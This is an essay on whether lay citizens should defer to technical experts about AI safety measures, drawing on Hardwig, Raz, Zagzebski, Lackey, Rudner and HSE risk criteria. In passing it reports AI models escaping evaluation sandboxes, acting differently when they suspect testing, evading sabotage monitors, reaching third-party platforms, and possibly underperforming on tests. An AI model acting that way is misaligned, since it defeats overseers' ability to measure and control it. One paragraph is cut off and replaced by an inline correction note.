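# Whether lay citizens should defer to technical experts on the adequacy of AI safety measures

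## Deference, adequacy and the argument from expertise

According to the argument from expertise, citizens should not rely on their own view of a technical matter, because experts are more likely to be right about it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the underlying problem to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Today the argument comes up wherever public and expert opinion differ; Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, gives climate change, vaccines and economics as examples. Artificial intelligence is a newer case. Companies now release AI systems that can find and exploit security flaws in software, and they tell the public that their safety measures make the release acceptable. Few people outside the field can check such a claim, and it is an open question whether they should therefore leave the judgement to those who can.

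On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5, which it described as "safe for general use". In April it had limited an earlier model of the same class to a small group of cyber defenders and software infrastructure providers, because such models can make cyberattacks easier and cheaper. The company attributed the wider release to changes in its safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a less capable model. An external bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak (a general way around the safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic conceded that complete prevention is probably impossible, but judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

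A citizen who reads the June announcement cannot repeat the tests and has no idea whether 1,000 hours is a lot. The same month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and its less guarded twin, Mythos 5, over concerns about what the models could do. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers that block more cybersecurity tasks. The restrictions do not prove the announcement wrong. Officials may have thought an attack was more likely than the company did, or they may have been willing to accept less risk. The likelihood of an attack is plainly a question for engineers, but it is less clear that they should decide how much risk to accept.

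### Experts and deference

A lay citizen is a member of the public without specialist knowledge of how developers build or test AI systems. Many highly educated people, including most heart surgeons, are lay citizens in this sense.

People use "expert" both for those who know a subject and for those reputed to know it. On Goldman's account, an expert in the objective sense has more true beliefs, or fewer false ones, about a domain than the vast majority of people. The expert must also know a substantial body of truths about the domain, since being slightly better informed than a badly misinformed public is not enough, and must be able to use that knowledge to answer new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed, rightly or wrongly, to be an expert in the objective sense. For the argument from expertise, a technical expert is someone who is an expert in the objective sense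 about a technical domain.

Someone can be one kind of expert without being the other. Grundmann, in *Experts*, points to unrecognised scientific geniuses, who have the knowledge without the reputation, and to charlatans, for whom the reverse is true. Two of his other examples bear more closely on AI. The phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert on personality, however well he knew his own doctrine, because nobody can competently read personality from the shape of a skull. So a field can have practitioners but no experts. Grundmann also imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get any answer at once from a brilliant friend. Max is almost always right, but he is not a mathematician. A company spokesman who passes on accurate answers from the engineers is in the same position.

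Grundmann defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about the domain than most people, reasons from it more reliably, and is competent enough as a result. If that is correct, expertise depends on access to evidence as well as skill. A developer's employees can see training records and internal transcripts that outsiders mostly cannot, so a university researcher of equal ability may know much less about a particular model.

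Deference means accepting another person's judgement because of who gives it, without having assessed the reasons for it. A reader who takes the company's security team's word that the safeguards work has deferred, while one who studies the bug bounty results and finds them convincing has not. Deference also varies in strength. Worsnip distinguishes giving an expert's word significant weight, which he finds hard to object to, from preemptive deference, in which the expert's judgement replaces one's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. Suppose a citizen knows that an earlier safeguard failed, and an expert tells her that the new one is reliable. She would still take the earlier failure into account if she weighed the expert's word, but would disregard it if she deferred preemptively.

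Deferring to experts about what to believe is different from giving up a say in a decision, although the argument from expertise tends to conflate the two. A citizen can believe everything an engineer tells her about a model and still write to her representative, vote for a candidate who wants stricter rules, or object that nobody consulted her. She can also leave a decision to a regulator whose reasoning she doubts. But the two are not wholly independent. Worsnip asks readers to imagine a totalitarian state that has convinced its citizens that everything it does is wise, and then holds free elections. Everyone has a vote, but the votes do not express values that are authentically the voters' own.

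### What "adequate" means

Safety measures are adequate if the risk that remains once they are in place is acceptable. A claim that they are adequate therefore depends on both a risk estimate, which is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how large it would be, and an acceptability threshold, which is the level of risk above which the activity should not go ahead.

Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about adequacy. For example, both might estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that criminals will use a certain model to shut down a hospital network, but only one might think the model's benefits to medical research justify that risk. Further testing might change their shared figure for R, but they could not use it to decide where to put T. Worsnip makes the same point about an epidemiologist, who has special knowledge of how a virus spreads but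 not of how to balance the risk of infection against disruption to a child's education. How societies set such thresholds for AI, and who should set them, is a separate dispute.

Public statements often combine the evidence about a safeguard and the threshold for adequacy in one phrase. When Anthropic called its safeguards robust enough, the test results provided evidence of robustness, and "enough" implied a threshold. The company partly explained that threshold when it said it aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. It also accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless requests. This policy was a choice about which failures to tolerate.

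The word "threshold" has another use in this field that is easy to confuse with T. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)|

[Correction: the marker in the unfinished paragraph just above is malformed. Delete that paragraph; the version below replaces it, and the section continues from there.]

"Threshold" also has another meaning in this field, which is easy to confuse with T. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, announced that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This threshold is a level of capability. A model that reaches it can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI must then add stronger safeguards, but the threshold does not settle how much risk may remain once they are in place.

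### The measures and the assurances

A citizen who wanted to judge adequacy for herself would have to examine several different things, beginning with how the developer trained the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra against an automated attacker that feeds it malicious instructions, so that it learns to resist them. On an internal test with instructions hidden in third-party content, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a large improvement that still leaves roughly one failure in 480 attempts.

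Evaluations test what a system can do or how it tends to behave. Anthropic tested a later model, Mythos 5.2, in more than 1,800 scenarios using a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the fall could be because the model behaved better when it suspected it was being observed.

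Safeguards against misuse include classifiers, refusals and restricted access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model in two forms, and gives the safeguards on Fable as the reason the company can offer that form to everyone. Early testing showed about 55% fewer blocked requests than with the previous Fable, and the company maintains that protection is as strong as before. A user may well notice the drop in blocked requests but has no way to confirm the claim about protection.

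Monitoring means watching a model while it works. OpenAI monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools, relying partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to commit certain acts of sabotage. Containment keeps a model from accessing systems it should not reach during training and testing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems after test versions of its models got into third-party platforms, and resumed only once it had cut off their internet access.

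The public learns about these measures mostly through expert assurances, which are statements by experts, or by organisations relying on them, that the measures are adequate. The most detailed common form is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's tests, safeguards and known weaknesses. System cards change after publication. Within three weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected some health results in its system card because a test had been misconfigured, and expanded the discussion of what its alignment evaluations could not establish.

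A safety case goes further, giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to one. Its discussion of misaligned models makes numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, and ends with limitations and an overall assessment of risk. This format lets critics say which step they reject. However, many of the estimates are verbal, and readers could take "somewhat likely" to mean a wide range of probabilities. A third form is the audit report, in which an outside body describes what it found when it checked a developer's systems or practices.

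Developers' own staff write the system cards and risk reports. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, and academics contribute research on the methods. Developers often publish outside findings in their own documents. OpenAI's Astra system card, for example, has sections on work by the UK institute and Apollo. These sources sometimes disagree, so a citizen told to trust the experts would first need to know which ones to trust. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz reads a later system card and notes that the model's scores on high-level biological tests fell slightly, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He conjectures that the model held back because it detected that it was being tested.

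### The argument in five lines

Set out in full, the argument from expertise runs as follows.

1. Whether the safety measures for an AI system are adequate is a technical matter.
2. There are technical experts on that matter.
3. Citizens can identify those experts.
4. The experts report honestly what they believe.
5. Conclusion: therefore citizens should accept the experts' judgement and not act on their own.

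Line 5 does not follow from lines 1 to 4. A citizen could accept all four and still ask why the experts' judgement should replace her own. The argument also needs the premise that she will be right more often if she adopts their judgement than if she combines it with hers. Even with that premise, it shows only what she should believe. To show how she should act, its defender must also assume that a person who believes the measures are adequate has no other good reason to oppose the release, such as that the public has not consented to it.

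The argument also risks shifting between two senses of "expert", when it needs a single sense throughout. Worsnip distinguishes a status conception, on which experts are the people the public treats as authorities, from a reliability conception, on which they must have a record of being right. Premise 3 looks safe on the status conception because status is easy to recognise, but status alone is a weak reason to defer. A record of being right is a strong reason, but a citizen can hardly check that record without knowing the subject herself.

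Supporters of deference accept the four premises and the inference to the conclusion. On their view, the reader of the June announcement should believe the safeguards are adequate if the people competent to judge them do, and it is not her job to work out what 1,000 hours of testing means. On a milder version, she need only give those people's judgment far more weight than her own impression.

Others reject premise 1 as it stands because they would separate the technical question of how large the risk is from the non-technical question of how much risk is acceptable. On this view, the citizen takes the experts' word on how likely a jailbreak is and what damage it could do, then decides with her fellow citizens whether that is too much.

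A third group would defer only to experts who pass certain tests. They accept the form of the argument but think premises 3 and 4 must be established case by case. Goldman has examined what evidence a novice could use to establish them. If nobody passes the tests, citizens need not defer, and premise 2 is also in doubt.

Those who want people to judge as citizens deny that the conclusion follows from the premises. They can accept every premise and still hold that people who will bear a risk are entitled to question it, organise against it and vote on it. Some also doubt premise 3 or 4 in the case of AI. Even a lay reader who cannot assess a classifier can see that the company vouching for the safeguards also sells the model.

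These positions can be combined to some extent. A citizen might insist on a say in setting the threshold but trust only experts who have passed her tests to estimate the risk. She might then defer to those experts preemptively, since her tests determine only whom she trusts, not whether she still weighs her own reasons alongside their judgment.

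## The case for deferring to technical experts

One of the oldest versions of the argument from expertise compares governing to navigation. In the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates describe a ship whose sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none has learned to navigate. A true captain has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, and the sailors call him a stargazer and a babbler for it. Lane (2024), in *Experts in Politics*, quotes the passage and notes that captains and doctors were favourite examples of both Socrates and Aristotle. Few people would want passengers to vote on how to land a plane, or relatives on a diagnosis. Plato thought that governing a city also takes a skill most people lack.

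The sailors misjudge the captain as well as themselves. They do not know that navigators steer by the stars, so they mistake his competence for idleness. A reader of Anthropic's June announcement may be just as unable to tell careful testing from careless testing.

Lane also gives the philosopher James Altham's well-known reply that knowing how to navigate does not entitle the captain to decide where the ship should go. A supporter of deference can accept this and still say that passengers should believe the captain about the rocks. A supporter who makes a claim only about what citizens should believe also does not have to answer David Estlund's objection that knowing better does not confer authority.

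### Why it can be rational not to think for oneself

Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence makes sense only after years of training. The belief about nuclear power is a judgement about adequacy as well as risk, a distinction Hardwig does not discuss.

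Hardwig argues that a layman can have good reason to hold a belief if he has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to hold it. The layman's reasons concern the expert's inquiry, such as how long it took and whether it was systematic. Even if he cannot carry out that inquiry, assess its results or understand them, Hardwig argues, his belief can still be rational. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. Hardwig denies that the layman's reasons are evidence for the belief itself. Worsnip points out that later philosophers mostly reject this denial, because a reliable person's word is evidence for what they say.

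Hardwig then makes the stronger claim that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Someone who tried to think for himself about everything would have crude and untested beliefs. A layman can raise objections, but only people with the relevant training can judge whether they are good, and he may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to him. He can check one expert by asking others, but then he is relying on more experts.

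Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reported measurements of 47 particle events. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and many of the authors could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number. The staff who write an AI developer's system card are probably in a similar position for much of its content.

Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These objections matter more to a layman than to another expert, who can test the argument directly. When experts disagree, Hardwig thinks the layman should suspend belief if he can.

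### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Hardwig's argument leaves open what a citizen should do with the reasons she already has. According to the theory of preemptive deference, which Joseph Raz developed for political authority and Linda Zagzebski extended to belief, she should set them aside. She first judges, as conscientiously as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth on a subject by believing the expert than by working it out herself. She then finds out what the expert believes about a particular question and adopts that belief. She still remembers her own reasons for or against it but no longer counts them. Zagzebski compares her to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may still be in a hurry, but does not weigh the hurry against the law.

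Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* connects preemption with trust. Parents who install cameras throughout the house do not really trust the babysitter. Likewise, someone who insists on checking an expert's answer against everything else she knows has not taken the expert's word.

Raz's main argument concerns a person deciding whether to sell some shares, whose financial adviser is right more often than he is. If he makes up his own mind first and then gives the adviser's opinion some extra weight, his error rate equals the adviser's when he ends up agreeing, but remains at his own, higher rate when he doesn't. He can match the adviser's record only by following the advice every time. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, recounts an experiment that Zagzebski uses to make the same point. When a light flashes green 75% of the time, rats always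 choose green and are right 75% of the time, while people tend to guess green only 75% of the time, which would make them right in about 62.5% of cases.

Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, adds an argument that does not depend on track records. In his example, someone asks what 175,998 plus 22,453 is, and Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, answers 198,451 within seconds. If your own calculation agrees with Bryan's, it changes nothing, and if it disagrees, you have probably made a mistake. Grundmann concludes that a layperson cannot rationally use her own reasons on a question once she knows what an authority thinks, provided the authority has probably taken those reasons into account. That condition is easy to meet in arithmetic but less certain for AI, where a nurse may know something the developer doesn't, such as how colleagues use a chatbot on a night shift.

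Lackey defends the rival view that expert testimony is one piece of evidence, often a strong one, to weigh with the rest. Courts treat expert witnesses this way. If their word were final, juries would have little to decide. She argues that under preemption, where the expert's word replaces a person's other reasons, people cannot reject an absurd claim from someone they regard as an authority, because they would need their other evidence to see that it was absurd. They also cannot choose between two authorities who disagree. Even if following the expert every time were the best policy, a citizen could do so by giving the expert's word enough weight to always outweigh her own reasons, without discarding them. Lackey thinks a better policy is to follow the expert except when the claim is highly doubtful.

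Grundmann replies that laypeople are bad at recognising the exceptions. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. The host then opens another door that does not hide the car and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but in several studies an average of 85% of people kept their first choice. Many would find the mathematicians' answer absurd. Grundmann also cites the psychologist David Dunning, who found that people feel confident when they can give reasons for a judgement, when it comes easily, or when it fits what they already believe. None of these is a good sign of accuracy in someone who knows little about the subject.

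Under preemption, as Grundmann understands it, a layperson sets aside only her own reasons about the subject itself and may still use what she knows about the expert. His example is Peter Duesberg, a respected molecular biologist who denied that a virus causes AIDS. A citizen with no knowledge of virology could have rejected this claim because Duesberg's colleagues had examined his arguments and did not accept them. Similarly, a reader of an AI company's announcement could consider that the company sells the model, but not her own impression that the classifiers sound flimsy, whereas Lackey would let her consider both.

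Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a middle position on when to trust an AI system's answers. The user defers by default, except when the question falls outside the system's tested domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparable authority disagrees, or she has reasons that the system's answer probably does not reflect. The same exceptions would make sense for human experts.

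### A worked example

Suppose an expert answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a citizen 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the expected results are:

| | Citizen right | Citizen wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 540 | 360 |
| Expert wrong | 60 | 40 |

In this numerical illustration of Raz's argument, the expert and the citizen disagree on 420 questions, and the expert is right on 360 of them, about 86%. A citizen who always defers gets 900 answers right. If she backs her own view in a random fifth of the disagreements, she gains 12 right answers and loses 72, which leaves her with 840.

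Overriding the expert helps only if the citizen can identify the cases in which the expert is wrong. Because the expert is right in six out of seven disagreements, a warning sign is useful only if it appears more than six times as often when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. If the citizen overrides the expert 50 times and is correct in 30 of those cases, her total of correct judgments rises to 910. Lackey has this kind of gain in mind, but Grundmann doubts that laypeople can achieve it.

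Keren accepts preemption but thinks Raz's argument fails to support it for beliefs, because a person can suspend judgement. The shareholder has no such option, since failing to decide has the same result as deciding not to sell. If the citizen suspended judgement whenever she and the expert disagreed, she would hold 40 false beliefs instead of 100, but she would also have no opinion on 420 questions, including 360 that the expert had answered correctly. Which policy is better depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to have no view.

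On these figures, a citizen who weighed the two opinions correctly would never reverse the expert's answer, but she would be 93% sure of it when they agreed and 86% sure when they disagreed. Someone who deferred preemptively would be 90% sure in both cases. This difference disappears if, as Grundmann assumes, the expert has already considered everything behind the citizen's opinion, because their errors are then not independent.

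The example assumes that the citizen knows both success rates. If the expert were right only 65% of the time, the expert would be right in just 55% of their disagreements, and deferring would make little difference. It is also not enough for the expert to be slightly more reliable than the citizen. Keren imagines Al, who is very likely to be wrong on some question, and Sue, a student who is slightly less likely to be wrong. Knowing that Sue is more reliable does not justify Al in believing what she tells him.

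The example also includes only one expert. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, their opinions would cancel out. Michael Huemer, whose argument Worsnip reports, concludes that the citizen still shouldn't rely on her own judgment. A question that divides experts is probably hard, so she should doubt that she is right even 60% of the time. The case for deference is much stronger when experts agree. If three independent experts, each right 90% of the time, gave the same answer, they would be wrong only about once in 730 times. Agreement among three engineers would not be this reliable if they had all relied on the same faulty test.

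Finally, the question has to be purely factual, and whether a model's safeguards are adequate is not a purely factual question. Keren notes that Raz's argument assumes the two possible mistakes are equally bad. A citizen who thought a wrongful release ten times worse than a needless delay could reasonably oppose a release over a one-in-seven chance that the expert was wrong to approve it.

### How well citizens judge risk

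The success rates in the example are invented, but psychologists have studied how accurately laypeople judge risks. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to estimate how many people died each year from 41 causes. Participants knew the true figure for one cause, as a reference point. They tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. They thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

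In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 experts on risk to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths from each activity, and the other groups' ratings did so much less. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic explained lay ratings largely by dread, which people feel towards hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new or hard to observe.

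Supporters of deference cite such results as evidence that citizens fear the wrong things. The mistake about tornadoes and asthma supports them, because the participants got a number wrong. The ranking of nuclear power is harder to interpret. The lay groups expected it to cause very few deaths in an ordinary year, but thought that a disastrous year could be far worse. They seem to have counted the possibility of catastrophe as part of the risk, which is not necessarily a factual mistake. Slovic himself saw wisdom as well as error in public attitudes. The study also had only 15 experts, and if they took "risk" to mean annual deaths, their ratings would naturally match the death figures. Lane also cites evidence that both experts and laypeople are overconfident when they make judgements under uncertainty.

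### Deference on AI safety

The case for deference is stronger in AI safety partly because the field is highly specialised, and even a simple-looking result can mislead someone who does not know how the test worked. A reader who hears that Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 will probably conclude that the danger has fallen by as much. An evaluator would first ask how often the model suspected a test, since it may behave differently when it does. Everyday use may make matters worse, because people who talk to a chatbot regularly can easily form an opinion about its safety, and ease of judgement is one of the cues that Dunning found unreliable.

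The field also changes quickly. What a citizen learned about the classifiers on Fable 5 may not be true of Fable 5.2, and few people have time to read every system card and its later corrections. However, rapid change also weakens the case for deference, because an expert's record with older models may be little evidence of how well they can judge new ones.

Citizens who wrongly believe a model is safe may tolerate a release that helps criminals attack hospitals, while those who wrongly believe it is dangerous may press a government to keep it from people who would use it to find and repair security flaws. A citizen who follows a general rule of caution therefore still has to estimate the risk, and an experienced evaluator will probably estimate it better than she will. It is uncertain how much better, and some critics doubt that anyone is yet an expert on whether AI safety measures are adequate.

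### Servility and lost skills

Deference can seem servile, and Kant mocked people who let a book think for them and a physician choose their diet. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, maintains that belief on authority is compatible with autonomy. On her theory, a person defers because she conscientiously judges that the authority is more likely to be right. Hardwig similarly observes that he can choose where to think for himself, though he cannot do it everywhere. Lackey objects that a cult member could pass Zagzebski's test, because the cult has shaped the judgement the member uses to apply it. Grundmann answers that laypeople can still check credentials, signs of bias and other experts' opinions. He admits that this may fail where a whole scientific establishment is corrupt, as Soviet biology was under Lysenko, but doubts that laypeople would do better there by relying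 on their own reasoning.

Another worry is that people who always defer will lose the ability to judge. Worsnip describes a possible vicious circle in which people who cannot assess the evidence defer to others, and so never learn to assess it. Lackey adds that someone who later loses faith in an authority may have no evidence of her own to fall back on. Grundmann thinks she could usually turn to another authority, but he accepts that universal deference would leave laypeople without understanding and, eventually, society without new experts.

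His solution is to separate practice from belief. An amateur mathematician can accept a theorem on an expert's word and still try to prove it to test his understanding. Similarly, a citizen could read the evidence in a system card, write down her own estimate of the risk, and then compare it with an outside evaluator's. She would believe the evaluator, but over time she would learn where her own estimates tended to go wrong.

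Thinking for oneself takes time, and for most people the effort may not be worthwhile. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, argues that the reason to do it is that it sometimes benefits the group, not that it benefits the thinker. A supporter of deference can accept this, because a citizen who believes the evaluator can still publish her own estimate and reasoning in case she has noticed something the evaluator missed.

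## The case for leaving acceptable risk to citizens

A citizen who believes every figure an evaluator gives her still has to decide whether the risk is worth taking. Some people would therefore divide the question of adequacy, with experts estimating the risk and citizens, directly or through their representatives, deciding how much of it to accept. William Lowrance set out this division in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), a book based on a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. Harold Davis wrote in *Public safety*, a Physics Today editorial on the book, that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, and that the public or its representatives must decide whether a thing is safe.

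Davis did not want the public to produce its own estimates, because he thought that only people with technical training could estimate risks definitively. He urged scientists to write to or telephone editors whose headlines misrepresented nuclear safety. Lowrance still kept the two tasks apart in later work, remarking in *Taking Chances on Risk Assessment* that six *Science* articles on "risk assessment" were more about how society should manage risks than about the science of estimating them.

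A supporter of this division can accept most of the case for deference. Her only objection is that knowing how often a classifier fails doesn't make the evaluator a better judge of whether cheaper medical research is worth an occasional hospital shutdown. Robert Dahl made the same point about nuclear strategy.

Whether someone counts as an expert or a citizen depends on the question, so a scientist can be either. Evans and Plows, in *Discriminating Citizens*, separate the technical phase of a decision, which aims at reliable knowledge, from the political phase. In the technical phase, they count anyone with relevant specialist experience as an expert, including farmers and patient activists without scientific credentials. In the political phase, experts take part as citizens, and an AI engineer has one vote on how much risk to accept, like everyone else.

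### A worked example

Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE regards a risk in the top region as unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. People tolerate risks in the middle region for benefits such as jobs or electricity, on the understanding that whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually demand further action on them. As a guideline, HSE sets the middle region for a member of the public between a 1 in a million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year.

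Suppose experts agree that an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills one million people, in a country of 70 million. The average person's yearly risk of dying in the accident is then

1/10,000 × 1/70 = 1/700,000

or about 1.4 in a million. This is 70 times lower than the limit for the public, and only just above the broadly acceptable level. It is roughly twice the risk that gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide posed to the average person in Britain in the late 1990s.

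Gas accidents do not kill a million people at once, however. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents at major industrial sites, which it considers intolerable if they would kill 50 or more people and have a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000. Read literally, this criterion would also let the AI system through, because 1 in 10,000 is a smaller chance than 1 in 5,000. But few people would want the same limit for 50 deaths as for a million, and HSE points readers to techniques for extending the criterion to other numbers. One simple extension makes the limit inversely proportional to the number of deaths, so that an accident twice as deadly has to be half as likely. For an accident that kills N people, the limit would be

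F(N) = 1/5,000 × 50/N

For a million deaths, the limit F is 1 in 100 million a year. The experts' estimate is 10,000 times higher. A society especially averse to catastrophes could square the last term, which would lower the limit to 1 in 2 trillion a year.

| Rule | Limit per year | Experts' estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 700,000 | 70 times below the limit |
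| 50 or more deaths, read literally | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Half the limit |
| Limit inversely proportional to deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times over the limit |
| Limit inversely proportional to deaths squared | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 200 million times over the limit |

The last two rows are illustrative. HSE's criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam. But the experts in the example agree on everything within their expertise, and whether the system passes still depends on the rule. A mathematician can work out what each rule implies, but choosing between the rules requires non-technical decisions about whether to judge a danger by each person's chance of dying or by the toll of a single disaster, and about how much worse one huge disaster is than many small ones.

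The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limit for large accidents on a political decision about a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements, ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE acknowledges that the boundaries between its risk categories reflect the values of the people and organisations with a stake in them, and that what a society tolerates may differ between peace and war.

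### Questions that science can state but not answer

The example assumed that experts could arrive at a figure of 1 in 10,000. For very rare accidents, they may have no way to do so. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions "trans-scientific" if they can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer them. One of his examples is whether a small dose of radiation, 150 millirems, raises the mutation rate in mice by 0.5%, as it would if the effect were proportional to the dose. Researchers would need about 8 billion mice to settle this by experiment at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at 60%.

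Another of Weinberg's examples is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers draw a tree of possible failures and combine the known failure rates of the components, which might give a figure of one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way the reactor could fail. Nobody can check the result directly either, because even a thousand reactors running for 10,000 years would be expected to have only one accident.

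Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is probably harder than estimating the chance of a reactor accident. Weinberg's engineers had test records for transistors and control rod bearings, but a language model has few parts with known failure rates. The chance of misuse also depends on what particular criminals decide to do, and Weinberg thought the behaviour of particular individuals was trans-scientific too, because people vary so much.

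A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, distinguished questions that are inherently beyond science from those that scientists cannot answer only because of what they currently know. Weinberg had blurred this useful distinction. How likely a given model is to evade its monitors may be a question of the second kind. If so, better evaluations could one day allow experts to answer it, but the people deciding on a release this year would still have to do so without an answer.

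Weinberg thought scientists still had something special to offer on trans-scientific questions. They know the facts that border on these questions, and they have a duty to make clear where science ends, which he thought they often failed to do. In the dispute over low-level radiation, neither side would admit that the question was unresolvable. He favoured formal hearings with cross-examination for such questions, and ordinary politics for questions of value. He argued that everyone affected has some right to be heard, citing the saying that the person whose shoe pinches can tell the shoemaker something.

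Weinberg acknowledged that public discussion can make an unlikely accident seem much more plausible than the engineers who first described it intended, and that public pressure may force a decision before researchers have finished their work. But he thought openness had made American reactors safer. At the time they had containment shells, while Soviet pressurised water reactors, designed with little public debate, had until recently been built without them. He admitted that an influential advisory committee on reactor safety could also explain the difference, so the comparison is weak evidence that public debate improves safety.

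If Weinberg is right, citizens also need a policy for cases in which there is no trustworthy estimate to compare with a threshold. HSE requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, and sometimes gives more weight to how bad an accident would be than to how likely it is. How far to take such caution is again a question about values.

### Whether the estimate is free of values

Dividing the question works best if experts can give a risk estimate that does not depend on anyone's values. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that they cannot. Rudner starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence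 that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel.

Rudner's point can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that a model's safeguards work, and suppose that releasing the model if they fail is c times as bad as holding it back if they work. Release has the lower expected cost when

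c(1 − p) < p, or equivalently p > c/(1 + c)

p has to be above about 91% if a wrongful release is 10 times as bad as a needless delay, and above 99.9% if it is 1,000 times as bad. An evaluator who simply announces that the safeguards work has therefore relied on some value of c, whether or not she has thought about it, and on the divided view she should not be the one to choose that value.

Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to others. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. A single verdict of safe or unsafe may be wrong for one of them, but both can use a probability. Likewise,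 a hospital and a games studio could reasonably reach different decisions from the same evaluation of an AI system.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is not the scientist's job either. This is defensible, since someone can be 90% confident of rain without accepting a theory about her own confidence. But Jeffrey admitted that Rudner's objection was among the weightiest against his view, and that the difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities to them.

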